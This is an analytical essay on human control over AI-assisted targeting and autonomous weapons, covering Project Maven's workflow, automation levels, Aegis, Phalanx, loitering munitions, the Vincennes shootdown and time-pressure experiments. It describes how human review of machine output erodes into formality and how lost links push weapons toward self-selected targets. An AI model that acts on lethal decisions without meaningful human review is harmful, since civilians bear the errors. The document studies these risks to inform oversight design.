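Early versions of Maven gave analysts many wrong detections to reject. Lawfare, drawing on the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, reports that more than half of the early detections were wrong, although during one live raid an algorithm detected someone hiding in bushes whom all the human screeners had missed. Later Bloomberg reporting, summarised in *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, said that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts.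 CSIS describes dramatic improvement since 2024 but gives no comparable accuracy figure.

Moving a detection into the targeting process takes three clicks, which Stanley described as "left click, right click, left click". The right click opens a menu with the option "Nominate to board", according to the screen descriptions in Flecto's *Multi-Domain AI*, an annotated account of the talk. A person therefore nominates the target, and can refuse by leaving the object alone. This differs from software that itself ranks people or buildings for attack, as Israeli systems have done in Gaza, although the yellow boxes may have steered the analyst's attention.

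The target then becomes a card on a board like those office teams use to track work, and it moves through columns for weapon pairing, execution and damage assessment. Reviewers rely largely on what their colleagues have attached to the card. Palantir's brochure describes photographs, documents and detections, warnings that intelligence is getting old, a display of nearby entries on the no-strike list, and a log of changes. A reviewer who sees that the pictures are three weeks old can ask for new ones or refuse the target. But a no-strike warning works only if somebody has put the building on the list. Each unit also sets its own approval requirements for sensitive targets.

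For an approved target, the software finds aircraft, vehicles or guns that could attack it and ranks them. Users can compare the options by time to strike, distance and fuel, and Flecto describes sliders for changing the weight of each criterion. In the demonstration, the top match was an armoured vehicle with a heavy machine gun, just over four minutes from the target. The user can accept it, change the weights or choose something else. Neither account lists expected harm to civilians among the ranking criteria, though CSIS notes that the interface also includes information about civilian populations. Someone must still weigh that harm, and a ranking by time, distance and fuel doesn't help them do so.

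The user orders the strike from the same interface. In the Army version described in *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), the software sends a request up the chain of command, where a superior can refuse it. The superior judges a package of label, evidence and weapon that other people and the software have assembled.

Afterwards, users watch the results through drones and other sensors and record the damage. According to Flecto, the final panel in the demonstration showed figures above 95 per cent for both destruction of the target and absence of collateral damage. This kind of assessment can correct a false report of a hit. It is less useful for detecting a misidentified target, because a civilian lorry that the software labelled as a missile launcher will look just as destroyed as a real launcher would.

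Staff used to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems. They now use a single interface, which Stanley presents as revolutionary. The old transfers were tedious and caused errors, but each one also gave someone a reason to look at the detection again.

### What Admiral Cooper's assurance covers

On 11 March 2026, during the US campaign against Iran, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that "humans will always make final decisions" on what to shoot, what not to shoot and when. DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026) notes that Cooper did not name the AI tools, which press reports identified as Maven and Anthropic's language model Claude.

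Taken literally, the assurance fits the Maven workflow, because a person nominates the target, another may approve it, and a person orders the strike. But "final" refers only to the end of the process, after software has already chosen which objects to highlight and which weapon to rank first.

In early 2024, Schuyler Moore, then Central Command's chief technology officer, had claimed more broadly that "every step that involves AI has a human checking in at the end," in remarks that TweakTown's *US military uses AI to carry out air strikes* reproduces. Checking every step is a better safeguard than a single check just before firing, because an analyst who rejects a bad label stops the mistake early. But it can fail in a way that a single check cannot, because each reviewer may rely on the other. The analyst may confirm a doubtful vehicle because an officer will decide later whether to attack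 it, and the officer may then approve the attack because an analyst confirmed the vehicle, so neither takes responsibility for the doubt.

David Deptula, a retired general who planned the coalition's air attacks in the 1991 Gulf War, told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI that supports the chain of steps leading to an attack and AI that controls it. By that test, Maven supports the chain, but so would a system whose users approved everything it proposed. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* quotes the opposite worry, that approval of targets could become "a mere formality". Cooper's assurance isn't enough to determine which description fits. That would require knowing how often staff reject a label, refuse a target or change the weapon, and how many planted errors they catch at each step.

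### What language models add

Palantir has added large language models to Maven since its first versions. These models work with text and can answer questions in ordinary English. Manson told Tech Policy Press, in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that US forces were using both computer vision and Claude within Maven in the Iran campaign. CSIS describes tools that let users analyse documents they upload, build assistants with access to their organisation's information, and create automated functions without programming.

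Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told Manson that language models can take in thousands of computer-vision detections and find patterns across time. They can also help analysts interpret an enemy's intent and develop courses of action. These tasks are predictive and prescriptive, so language models extend the machine's role well beyond drawing boxes around detected objects.

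It also changes what checking involves. An analyst can compare a yellow box with the vehicle inside it in a second or two. If a language model concludes from 3,000 detections that a brigade is preparing to move, the analyst can't confirm or refute that from any single picture. The analyst needs to see which detections the model used, whether it ignored others, and what else could explain the pattern. An assistant that links each claim to its evidence makes that possible, but following the links uses up some of the time the summary saved.

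An anonymous official at the same agency told Manson that language models increase targeting speed fivefold, on top of a tenfold increase from computer vision. Neither figure measures the quality of the extra targets. Prescriptive tools have had a mixed record at Central Command. By the time Moore spoke in 2024, the command had tried algorithms that recommended weapons and plans of attack and found that they "frequently fell short". CSIS reports that features still in development that year are now in wide use.

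### Designing the review

Experiments give some support to the idea that recommending is riskier than describing. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined the results of 18 experiments. With more automation, people performed better in routine conditions and, less consistently, had a lighter workload. They also knew less about what was going on and coped worse when the automation failed. These costs were most likely to appear when automation went from analysing information to selecting an action. The experiments came from various fields and all predate current AI, but that step corresponds to the one from drawing a yellow box around an object to recommending a strike.

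An earlier experiment resembles the Maven workflow. In *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*, Ericka Rovira, Kathleen McGarry and Raja Parasuraman (2007) had 18 people choose how to attack targets under time pressure. One aid only organised the information. Three others recommended attacks by ranking every option, listing the top three or giving only the best one. When the automation was usually right, its occasional errors reduced people's accuracy more with all three kinds of recommendation than with the organised information. When it was wrong more often, its errors reduced accuracy with both recommendations and organised information.

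Designers often suggest showing several options instead of one, so that the person has to choose. Rovira and colleagues' results suggest that a ranked list may not be enough, since people can just take the top entry. Several options probably help more if they differ in a way that matters to the decision. A commander has to think about civilians when choosing between a fast strike with a large blast and a slower one with a small blast, but not when choosing among three aircraft listed in order of fuel consumption.

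It also matters whether people see the machine's answer before or after they form their own. In *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems* (2004), Mary Cummings argued that once a computer has offered a solution, people tend to disregard contrary information or stop looking for it. If so, they should do better to form a view first. In *The Impact of AI Errors in a Human-in-the-Loop Process* (2024), Ujué Agudo, Karlos Liberal and colleagues tested this with two experiments in which people judged defendants in imaginary criminal cases. Wrong advice from a supposed AI system made their judgements less accurate, particularly when they saw it before giving their own.

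Having analysts judge the video before they see the software's output would be difficult in Maven, because the box is already there when they open it. It would also give up much of the time the software saves, because analysts would have to search the whole picture. A unit could still hide the boxes on a small random sample of images and ask analysts to mark what they see. This would keep them in practice at searching and show which objects the software misses.

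A distracted reviewer delays an attack if the system needs approval, but lets it go ahead if the system only allows a veto. Requiring approval is therefore safer for anyone the software has mistaken for a target, but this advantage disappears if the reviewer approves out of habit.

Either arrangement also depends on how much one person has to supervise. Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain (2007), in *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles*, tested 42 US Navy personnel on a simulator based on the Tomahawk cruise missile. They supervised 8, 12 or 16 missiles and had to redirect missiles in flight to urgent new targets while doing other tasks. With 16, they did significantly worse on three measures of performance and knew less about the situation. The missiles largely flew themselves, so the limit came from the decisions left to the operator.

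The ICRC, like Bode, recommends letting users check an output against another source. A 2025 test suggests that having another source available is not always enough. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, Ayesha Ali and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases and optional advice from GPT-4o. All the doctors had taken a course on using AI critically and could consult their usual references. Some received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases, and they scored 73 per cent on average, compared with 85 per cent for the others. Diagnosis differs from targeting, and newer models make fewer mistakes than GPT-4o. But the flawed advice seems to have misled even experts who had strong reasons to be careful and did not have to use it.

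A system that merges many feeds can also make one source look like several. Suppose Maven's computer vision mislabels a lorry as a missile launcher. The label appears on the map, a language model includes it in a summary of enemy activity, and the target card cites the summary. A reviewer finds the launcher in three places, all because of the same labelling error. An intercepted radio call or a fresh look at the original video would be an independent check, and a good interface would show the reviewer which items share an origin.

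### Do these tools free people to judge?

Supporters of Maven argue that it enlarges human agency. In a *Written Statement for the Record* to a House subcommittee, Stanley (2026) recalled intelligence analysts who spent sixteen-hour days watching drone video for tiny anomalies. Software that alerts them when something appears would spare them this work and, in Stanley's words, "amplify human judgment". Drew Cukor, Project Maven's founding director, told an interviewer in March 2026 that staff used to spend 97 per cent of their time getting the data together and 3 per cent analysing it.

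A tired analyst in the fifteenth hour of a shift has little meaningful agency, and more staff could not have solved the problem. One commercial satellite company told CSIS in 2022 that a single analyst would need 85 years to look through one day of its pictures. Without software, nobody would have examined most of them, so a machine that searches them is not taking a judgement away from anyone.

Probasco gives an example of people gaining influence over the software as well. Soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps noticed that an algorithm was performing less well as the weather changed, and they consulted the developers, who quickly improved it. The soldiers understood the tool well enough to see it failing and could get it improved, which is fuller agency than rejecting bad labels one by one.

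The best-known evidence for the benefits comes from the same corps, which developed Maven through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. These began with simulations and ended with units firing live rounds at practice targets. Probasco found that a cell of roughly 20 people could match the time-critical targeting cell of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000 staff and a reputation as the most efficient in US history. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) dates this result to 2022, while CSIS places it in the 2023 and 2024 exercises.

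This is remarkable productivity, even if an exercise against practice targets is easier than a war. But it is weak evidence about judgement, because the corps's commander assessed progress by the efficiency of targeting, and the published comparison omits how many targets each cell wrongly approved or rejected.

If Cukor's percentages held for the 2003 cell, its 2,000 people spent 3 per cent of their working time on analysis, equivalent to 60 full-time analysts. Even if software did all the collecting for the 20-person cell and its members did nothing but analyse, each target would get at most a third as much human analysis as before, assuming the same number of targets. This would be true even though each person would spend far more of the day on judgement. Cukor was speaking generally, so the exact figures are unreliable, but the smaller cell would still do less analysis unless the old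 one spent 1 per cent or less of its time on it.

An army could instead keep 60 people, let the software collect the data, and have three times as many analysts to question each target as the small cell has. But according to Probasco, Army leaders hoped to use Maven to make 1,000 decisions an hour.

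## Automation levels in weapons, from manual fire to self-selected targets

Maven's users may have little time to think, but one of them must still order each strike. Some weapons can fire without such an order, and US warships have carried one since 1980. Engineers usually use a ten-level scale to classify the many arrangements between a gun that a sailor aims by hand and a missile that finds its own target.

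### The ten levels

The scale grades how much of a decision the computer makes before a person must or can act. It comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely controlled vehicles that search underwater and recover objects.

| Level | What the computer does | What the person can do about the action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carries out what the person has decided | Decides alone |
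| 2 | Lists the options | Chooses |
| 3 | Lists the options and suggests one | Chooses, and may ignore the suggestion |
| 4 | Selects an action | Performs it or not |
| 5 | Selects an action and performs it if the person approves | Must approve |
| 6 | Selects an action, announces it and performs it unless stopped | Approval has become a veto |
| 7 | Acts, then always reports | The veto has gone |
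| 8 | Acts, and reports if asked | No veto |
| 9 | Acts, and selects whether to report | No veto |
| 10 | Selects whether to act at all, and whether to report | No veto |

Levels up to 5 keep a person in the loop, level 6 puts the person on the loop, and levels 7 and above leave the person off the loop.

Definitions of level 6 differ in how long the person has to veto. In the 1978 wording, the computer informs the person "in plenty of time to stop it". The 2000 version, which engineers now usually quote, gives the person only "a restricted time to veto". The time-limited veto that Bode describes and the lasting one that Wood requires could therefore both be at level 6, although only a long veto lets someone look at the target again.

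Levels 7 to 10 differ mainly in what the person learns afterwards. This information hardly matters for a single missile that has already hit, but it matters a great deal for a gun that fires in bursts, because a crew that hears about a bad shot can prevent the next one. Such a gun could be at level 7 for each shot and level 6 for the engagement as a whole.

### Why a weapon has no single level

In December 2026, Militarnyi's *Achilles Fighters Test AI KIT in Combat* (2026) reported what its headline called the world's first AI-controlled mission by an unmanned ground vehicle. A Ukrainian brigade and the company Tencore had tested software that steered the vehicle by itself during a combat mission. The test was of navigation, though the headline could suggest that the software also chose what to shoot. A vehicle can drive itself at level 7 while a soldier aims and fires its gun at level 1.

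With a homing missile such as the heat-seeking AIM-9, a pilot chooses the target and fires, and the missile then steers itself without further human input. The AIM-9 was first used in combat in 1958, according to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2021). Jeffrey Caton, in a paper for the US Army War College, accordingly wants military doctrine to treat autonomy as a function that varies, not as a fixed property of a system.

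In 2012 the Defense Science Board, a group of advisers to the Pentagon, published *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems*, which has a section headed "Defining Levels of Autonomy is Not Useful". The Board had seen the armed services, and even groups within one service, spend time and money on rival definitions. The services had also turned the levels into development plans, as if a vehicle at level 6 were simply a better product than one at level 4.

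The Board thought these plans misapplied the scale by treating a whole vehicle as operating at one level and each level as harder to build than the one below. In a real mission, several functions run at once, and control of each can pass between a person and a computer as conditions change. Developers who work towards a particular level may also neglect the displays that let a commander see whether the machine is still doing what the mission needs. The Board proposed that designers instead examine who makes which decisions at each rank and in each phase of a mission.

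Published scales also rarely agree with one another. War on the Rocks' *Between a Roomba and a Terminator* gives this as a reason for the Board's decision to drop them. A drone's "level 4" rating means little unless the reader knows which scale it comes from.

Sheridan's *Modeling Human–System Interaction* (2017) replies that the scale responded to the popular idea that a system is either automated or not, and that its inventors never meant it as guidance for designers. The Board's own account supports this defence, since it describes the original levels as a vocabulary for the state of interaction between human and machine at any given time during a mission.

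This use is modest but valuable for weapons. For one function at one moment, a level shows whether somebody must act before the weapon fires, whether somebody can still stop it, or neither. It doesn't show whether that person understands the situation. The Board's complaint is convincing as advice to people who buy vehicles, but its claim that humans supervise all systems to some degree is less convincing. Nobody supervises a landmine, so a scale that places it at the top end describes it better than the Board's claim does.

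### How a crew changes the level: Aegis

Aegis, a combat system on more than eighty US Navy warships, connects a ship's radar to its missiles and other weapons. Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) describes the four Aegis settings. Captain Pete Galluch, then head of the Navy's Aegis training centre, demonstrated them with simulated threats.

In the manual setting, sailors prepare the attack step by step and then fire, which took them well under a minute. In Semi-Auto, the computer prepares part of the firing solution, the information the missile needs to reach its target, and this cut the time by more than half. Auto SM automates more of the preparation, but a person must still act before the missile launches. In Auto-Special, the computer fires at any threat that meets its criteria unless a person intervenes, and the simulated missile launched within a few seconds.

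Only Auto-Special goes past level 5, and the crew decides in advance when it applies. Months before a deployment, officers and senior sailors use intelligence about the region to draft rules, which the Navy calls doctrine, and the captain approves them. Each rule assigns a setting to a kind of threat. A ship might use Auto SM against aircraft and Auto-Special against cruise missiles, which may give less warning. The automation level can therefore differ between two objects on the same radar screen.

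When the ship arrives, the crew tests the rules with the weapons disabled to see whether anything in the area would trigger one. Only the captain, or an officer the captain has authorised in writing, may activate the rules. Galluch was happy to sail for months with none active, and would save the most automatic ones for an attack with more missiles than the ten or twelve people on watch could follow. The operators of the Patriot air defence system in 2003 had much less influence over their system's rules. They could choose among a few modes, whose rules other people had written years before.

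Even in Auto-Special, the software's most automatic setting, the ship cannot fire until someone turns a key that connects power to the weapons. In the demonstration, the key was off when the simulated threat appeared, and the missile launched only after an officer turned it. Turning the key amounted to approving the shot, which put it at level 5. If the key had already been on, the shot would have been at level 6. A record of the software setting alone would not distinguish the two cases.

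The officer turned the key off as soon as the missile had launched. In a final drill, Galluch had the crew destroy the missile in flight, so they could stop an attack even after launch.

These precautions protect against an unwanted launch by the computer but not against human error. In 1988 the crew of the Aegis cruiser Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down.

### The Phalanx gun

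Phalanx gives its crew fewer ways to intervene. It is a radar-guided gun that defends a ship against missiles and aircraft that have got past the ship's other weapons. According to the U.S. Navy fact file *MK 15* (2021), it can on its own search for, detect, evaluate, track and fire at a target, then assess whether it has destroyed it. In manual mode, which is level 4, the system identifies a threat and recommends firing, but an operator fires the gun. In automatic mode, it completes the whole sequence, and the operator can only override it.

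That override nominally puts the automatic mode at level 6. The gun fires 4,500 rounds a minute at missiles and aircraft, so it would empty its 1,550-round magazine in about 21 seconds. *Close-in Weapons Systems* (Kunstmann, 2025), a US Navy article, describes such guns as a defence against threats seconds from impact that responds faster than humans can. A sailor who sees the gun turn towards the wrong aircraft may be able to cut the burst short, but cannot recall rounds already fired. The most important human decision is whether to switch on the automatic mode, and it depends on what else is flying nearby.

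The newer Block 1B version of the Phalanx gun can also fire at small boats and helicopters, but it keeps a person in the loop for them. These targets need more human judgement because they are easier to confuse with something else. A fast boat may be carrying smugglers, fishermen or attackers, whereas hardly anything innocent flies at a warship at the speed of a missile.

The gun's designers built it to work alone, and the Navy connected it to Aegis only later. A captain could therefore keep the ship's missiles under manual control while the gun is in automatic mode, so no single automation level would describe the whole ship.

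### Choosing the target type, area and time in advance

*Hands on the Trigger*, a report by the advocacy group ARI (2026), groups Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot with Harpy-class loitering munitions. All can, under defined conditions, engage a target without a person firing each shot. People sometimes conclude that armed forces have used full automation for decades and that newer weapons raise no new problem.

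Scharre rejects this conclusion in the U.S. Army's *Critical Thinking with Paul Scharre*. He argues that an Aegis ship would be comparable to a Harpy if the crew set it to Auto-Special, pointed it at enemy territory and got off. An Aegis crew stays with its weapon and can turn it off, whereas a Harpy's users have to exercise their agency before launch because nobody stays with it.

Commanders and operators can limit what an autonomous weapon may attack, where and for how long. Blanchard and Bruun explain that these weapons work from target profiles, which are technical descriptions that the software compares with what its sensors detect. A profile might be the signal of a certain radar or the shape of a tank. Under the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which CNAS (2023) published with notes on its changes, engagements should also stay within a time and an area consistent with the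 intentions of commanders and operators.

Limiting the area and duration of a weapon's search can greatly reduce the risk of hitting the wrong target. Suppose that, on average, one civilian lorry that the software would misclassify as a missile launcher drives into each 100 square kilometres every ten hours. A munition that searches 10 square kilometres for half an hour would encounter such a lorry on about one launch in 200. A munition that searches 1,000 square kilometres for ten hours would encounter about ten per launch. Both have the same software and automation level, but only the user of the first can be fairly confident about what it will hit.

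In *A Human-Centric Framework*, a US Army War College monograph, Brennan Deveraux (2026) argues that the debate over autonomous weapons concentrates too much on what an operator can do after activation. Deveraux proposes instead to train and certify the staff who plan missions with these weapons, make a commander responsible for their release, require a checklist of restrictions for each mission, and investigate attacks that go wrong.

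According to Wood, humans control such a launch only if there are limits on what the weapon may attack. Deveraux goes further and claims that humans are "always in control" of these weapons because they design them, give them missions and decide where to use them. By that standard, soldiers who bury a mine still control it when it kills a farmer ten years later. Earlier choices preserve human agency only as far as the people making them can foresee what the weapon will encounter.

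Some older weapons choose individual targets from a group that people have selected. The Army Tactical Missile System was designed to carry six submunitions up to 190 miles and release these smaller weapons to attack separately. People selected a group of enemy armoured vehicles, and each submunition searched for one to attack. The choice hardly mattered if the group contained only tanks, but if an ambulance of similar shape had joined the column since the launch, nobody could have made the submunitions avoid it.

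### Loitering munitions

A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a warhead that circles an area until it has a target, then dives into the target. Because it can wait, its user may not know when it will strike, so limits on area and time matter more than for most missiles.

The Israeli Harpy searches for signals from enemy radar stations. This target profile is fairly narrow, since few other things transmit like a military radar. But it does not include the radar's surroundings, and an enemy can park a radar beside a hospital.

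Many other loitering munitions send video to an operator, who chooses the target or approves the attack. Bode observes that armies usually require human approval, but that some of these weapons appear able to attack without it. For those weapons, approval is a rule about how soldiers use them, which a commander could drop without buying anything new. Bode also cites reports from 2023 and 2024 that Ukrainian munitions were striking without approval in the last stage of flight. A major reason an army might want this is that the operator's radio link can fail.

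### How a broken link creates demand for automation

A pilot who steers a drone by radio needs one signal to carry commands to the drone and another to bring back its video. An enemy can drown out the commands by transmitting noise on the same frequencies. A radio signal weakens with the square of the distance it travels, so a jammer 500 metres from the drone reaches it 400 times more strongly than an equally powerful controller 10 kilometres away. Engineers can counter jamming, for example by changing frequency, but it becomes harder to resist as the drone approaches a defended target. Hills and buildings may also block the signal when the drone descends. The pilot is therefore most likely to lose control in the last seconds before the hit.

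Onboard guidance does the steering during those seconds. While the picture is still clear, the pilot marks a vehicle on the screen. The software then finds that vehicle in each new video frame and steers towards it without further commands. An enemy transmitter, rather than the pilot, therefore moves the steering from level 1 to level 7 or higher.

Network restrictions, like jamming, can cut a weapon's link to its operator. In November 2026, Kryzhanivska (2026) reported in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that Starshield, SpaceX's satellite service for governments, had new speed restrictions across Ukrainian-held territory and the front line. The restrictions disrupted crews who intercept Russian drones, and after three days every mission that relied on the service had reportedly failed. An army whose weapons depend on another organisation's network has a reason to automate even if its enemy has no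 jammers.

Losing the radio link to a drone creates pressure to automate it, but a commander can instead choose a technology that keeps a person in charge. Both sides in Ukraine, for example, fly drones that unwind a thin optical fibre behind them. Radio jamming does not affect the fibre, so the pilot keeps control until the drone hits its target, though the cable can snag or break and limits how far the drone can go.

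### Following a chosen target and finding a new one

A drone that loses contact with its pilot can continue towards the vehicle the pilot marked, search for another vehicle of the same type, or crash somewhere harmless. Only searching for a new target would make it an autonomous weapon. Whoever programs the response to a lost link therefore makes an important targeting decision, probably long before the flight.

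Wood and colleagues draw a related distinction within what manufacturers call "last mile" autonomy. Some weapons always make the final selection themselves, within limits their users set. Examples include anti-radar missiles and a long-range anti-ship missile that can pick out one vessel in a group. Other weapons take over only if communications fail. Wood and colleagues doubt that many of these are properly autonomous weapons, since a person normally controls them, but whether one qualifies depends on what it does when communications fail.

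The boundary can also become unclear during an attack. Suppose a pilot marks a lorry, the link fails, and the lorry disappears behind trees. Three seconds later a lorry comes out on the other side, and the software pursues it. If it is a different lorry, the software has in effect chosen a new target, even though its designers thought of it as following the old one. Software that abandons the attack whenever it loses sight of its target would avoid this mistake, but would also miss many genuine targets. Military buyers ought to ask whether a product continues an attack after losing sight of its target and, if so, for how long.

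It also matters how well a weapon recognises objects. The South Korean anti-tank missile Cheongeom can lock on to fixed targets without its operator in an emergency, using software trained on more than 800,000 images. Wood and colleagues calculate that this many images would make less than ten hours of footage at cinema speed, though 800,000 varied pictures contain far more information than ten hours of one film. The number of images is still a poor guide to reliability unless the manufacturer also reports how often the missile picks the wrong object in smoke, snow or a town.

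### What is in use in Ukraine, and what is only claimed

Guidance for the end of an attack has reached the battlefield. Bode cites reports of this, and at least two Ukrainian companies, TAF Drones and The Fourth Law, offer modules for it. Russia has fielded autonomous guidance too. Kryzhanivska's brief of 5 December 2026 describes a strike on Kyiv on 2 December with drones that used it, and says Russia began working on such technology in 2023. In October, Kryzhanivska relayed a Ukrainian statement that Russia had begun to deploy Koshchei, a fast reconnaissance drone with AI functions and obstacle avoidance.

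None of this shows that the drones chose their own targets. A drone that navigates without satellite signals may still be flying to coordinates an officer entered, and obstacle avoidance only helps it get there.

The Ukrainian ground robot's navigation software had reached combat testing by December 2026. Wood and colleagues describe a more ambitious test, in which the German company Helsing let its Centaur software fly a Gripen fighter in mock combat against another Gripen with a human pilot. The software controlled both the flying and the tactics, while a person on board supervised. A pilotless aircraft with a broken communications link would not have that form of supervision.

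The evidence for unaided target selection in Ukraine is weaker. Kryzhanivska reports that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator, but this describes a capability rather than a documented attack. Analysts cited in the same brief warn that Russia has been sending jet-powered drones in daylight, when they are less effective, to train and calibrate autonomous systems for later attacks.

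Ukraine says that an AI-guided interceptor hit a Russian jet-powered Geran-5 drone head-on (Laichter, 2026, *AI-guided drone takes down Geran-5 head-on, Ukraine says*). Interceptors typically chase their targets and strike from behind. "AI-guided" describes how the interceptor reached the Geran, but not whether a person had selected the target first. A mistake would also have different consequences from one over a town road. The Geran has no crew, so the main danger in the air is that the interceptor hits a friendly or civilian aircraft instead.

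Video of a successful strike rarely shows whether the operator or the software chose the target, because a drone following a vehicle its operator marked looks the same in the last few seconds as one that found the vehicle by itself. The drone's log could show this if it records when the operator marked the target, when the link failed and whether the software changed targets afterwards.

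## Speed, volume and the time left for each decision

A drone's log may show that an operator marked a target, but not whether the operator had time to judge it. People can run out of time when a threat arrives within minutes or seconds, when a list contains more targets than its reviewers can study, or when one person has too many machines to supervise.

When the time for a decision runs out, a person still formally decides, but the result is the default, which would have followed if nobody had thought about the case. A warship's crew, for example, fires on an approaching aircraft it has not identified. A reviewer with forty targets left approves the next one because it looks like the last. A drone whose operator is busy elsewhere continues its task, whether circling or attacking.

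### Seven minutes aboard the Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 near the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried the Aegis combat system, but its captain ordered the attack himself. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) reconstructed what happened from the ship's data tapes and the crew's testimony. Distances below are in nautical miles.

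| Time (UTC) | Distance | Altitude recorded by Aegis | Aboard the Vincennes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 miles | 900 feet | Radar detects the aircraft, and an operator labels it "unknown assumed enemy" |
| 06:50 | 34 miles | 6,160 feet | An operator reports a transponder code that Iranian F-14 fighters use |
| 06:51 | 28 miles | about 7,000 feet | The ship tells headquarters it will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away; an officer calls out that it may be an airliner |
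| 06:52 | 20 miles | about 10,000 feet | The captain holds fire |
| 06:53 | 16 miles | 11,230 feet | Late in this minute, the captain hears that the aircraft is descending |
| 06:54:05 | about 12 miles | about 12,400 feet | The captain turns the firing key |
| 06:54:43 | 8 miles | 13,500 feet | The first missile hits |

The captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire, and he spent much of that time on a gunfight with Iranian small boats that had begun at 06:43. When one of his ship's guns jammed, the ship turned so sharply to aim the other that books and loose equipment fell to the floor of the command centre. One operator pressed the same button more than twenty times because a colleague had not completed the step that would make it work.

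The default in this case was to fire. Regional orders required crews to treat every aircraft coming from Iran as an assumed enemy, so the crew needed evidence that this one was harmless. It had taken off 27 minutes late from an airfield that fighters also used, and it did not answer the ship's warnings. *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), by the director of the US Navy's history office, notes that the ship sent these warnings on distress frequencies but not on air traffic control frequencies. Nobody knows whether the pilot heard them. The captain held fire once, at 20 miles, because the ship had not detected a fighter's radar. But the ship's defensive missiles would become less effective inside 10 miles, and by then he thought he could wait no longer.

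Aegis had recorded a steady climb and only the airliner's real transponder code, a type that civilian aircraft use. The investigators concluded that the captain "might not have engaged" if he had relied on the system alone. Instead, he relied on his air-defence adviser, who relied on an operator who kept reporting a descent. The adviser did not check the altitude on the readout directly in front of him, and the large shared screens could not show altitude in real time. Medical experts whom the investigators consulted suggested "scenario fulfilment" as an explanation, in which someone convinced that a fighter is attacking dismisses data that do not fit.

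Cox has a simpler explanation for the reported descent. Aegis first numbered the airliner 4474, then switched to 4131, the number another ship was using for it. The captain asked about 4474, but that number now belonged to a US Navy jet descending towards its carrier. He was told that 4474 was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the jet. The tapes give this some support, since they show that an operator briefly called up 4474 when it was 110 miles away and flying at 448 knots. Two of the crew later remembered the airliner flying at 445 and 450 knots, though it never flew much faster than 385.

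If Cox is right, the crew looked up the wrong aircraft, partly because the system had changed a track number, and did not notice that the correct altitude was on their consoles. Knowingly or not, they disregarded output they should have trusted because they were rushed. Time pressure can therefore lead operators to disregard correct output as well as to obey the machine when they shouldn't.

The officers who reviewed the investigation disagreed about how much the altitude mattered. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that a correct altitude would have settled the question, since an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still attack. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. If Crowe was right, the default was so strong that even a correct altitude might not have saved the airliner.

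David Carlson, captain of the nearby frigate Sides, judged from his own radar that the aircraft was a civilian airliner. According to Cox, he did not tell the Vincennes because he assumed that its Aegis radar gave a better picture. It did, but the people making the decision on the Vincennes were not using the radar's altitude data.

### Experiments with advice and a clock

Time pressure can make people follow bad advice from software more often. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) asked people to choose medicines for imaginary sick aliens by applying rules to their symptoms. Some saw an AI recommendation before answering, and others only after giving a first answer. In an experiment with 316 people, those under time pressure answered faster and followed wrong advice more often when the advice came first. The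 researchers did not find this difference among people without time pressure.

Their other experiment, with 159 people, had mixed results. The researchers switched the time pressure on and off between five-minute blocks. People changed their behavior when the pressure first appeared, but did not change back when it was removed. If targeting staff respond the same way, those who learn to hurry on the first day of a war may keep hurrying when there are fewer targets.

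People who are short of time can also be right to follow the machine more often. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 people pairs of photographs for two, five or ten seconds. Each person judged whether the two faces matched, then saw the verdict of a simulated recognition system and could change their answer. They knew the system was right 92.3 per cent of the time. Its help improved their accuracy most when they had only two seconds to look.

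Even with this help, people were less accurate on average than the system alone, and their accuracy fell whenever the system was wrong. Only two of the system's 26 verdicts at each viewing time were wrong, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether such errors are harder to catch when people have less time. An earlier version with an easier test showed the same pattern, but the effects were not statistically significant.

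In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, an experiment on airport security, accuracy fell from 90.4 per cent under low time pressure to 83.7 per cent under high time pressure. An automated aid did not help, and accuracy was slightly lower with it (86.3 per cent) than without it (88.3 per cent). Time pressure mainly made people miss objects, with a smaller increase in false alarms. This is worrying for target review because a reviewer looking for signs of civilians does a similar search.

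An idea from Swaroop and colleagues could connect these results with the Vincennes. People often start from the first answer they receive, called an anchor, and adjust it as they learn more, but when short of time they stop adjusting too early. In the alien experiment, the anchor was the software's advice. On the Vincennes, it was a colleague's report of an F-14, and the crew gave too little weight to the data that contradicted it. On this account, people in a hurry rely too much on whatever they hear first, whether it comes from a machine or a person. The idea fits both cases, but neither the experiment nor the investigation tested it on a military crew.

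### A list too long to study

The time available to review a target depends on how many people review the list and how long they work:

Time per target = reviewers × seconds each works ÷ number of targets

Twenty reviewers working round the clock for a day have 480 hours between them. That gives them about 29 minutes per target if they review 1,000 targets, and just under six minutes if they review 5,000.

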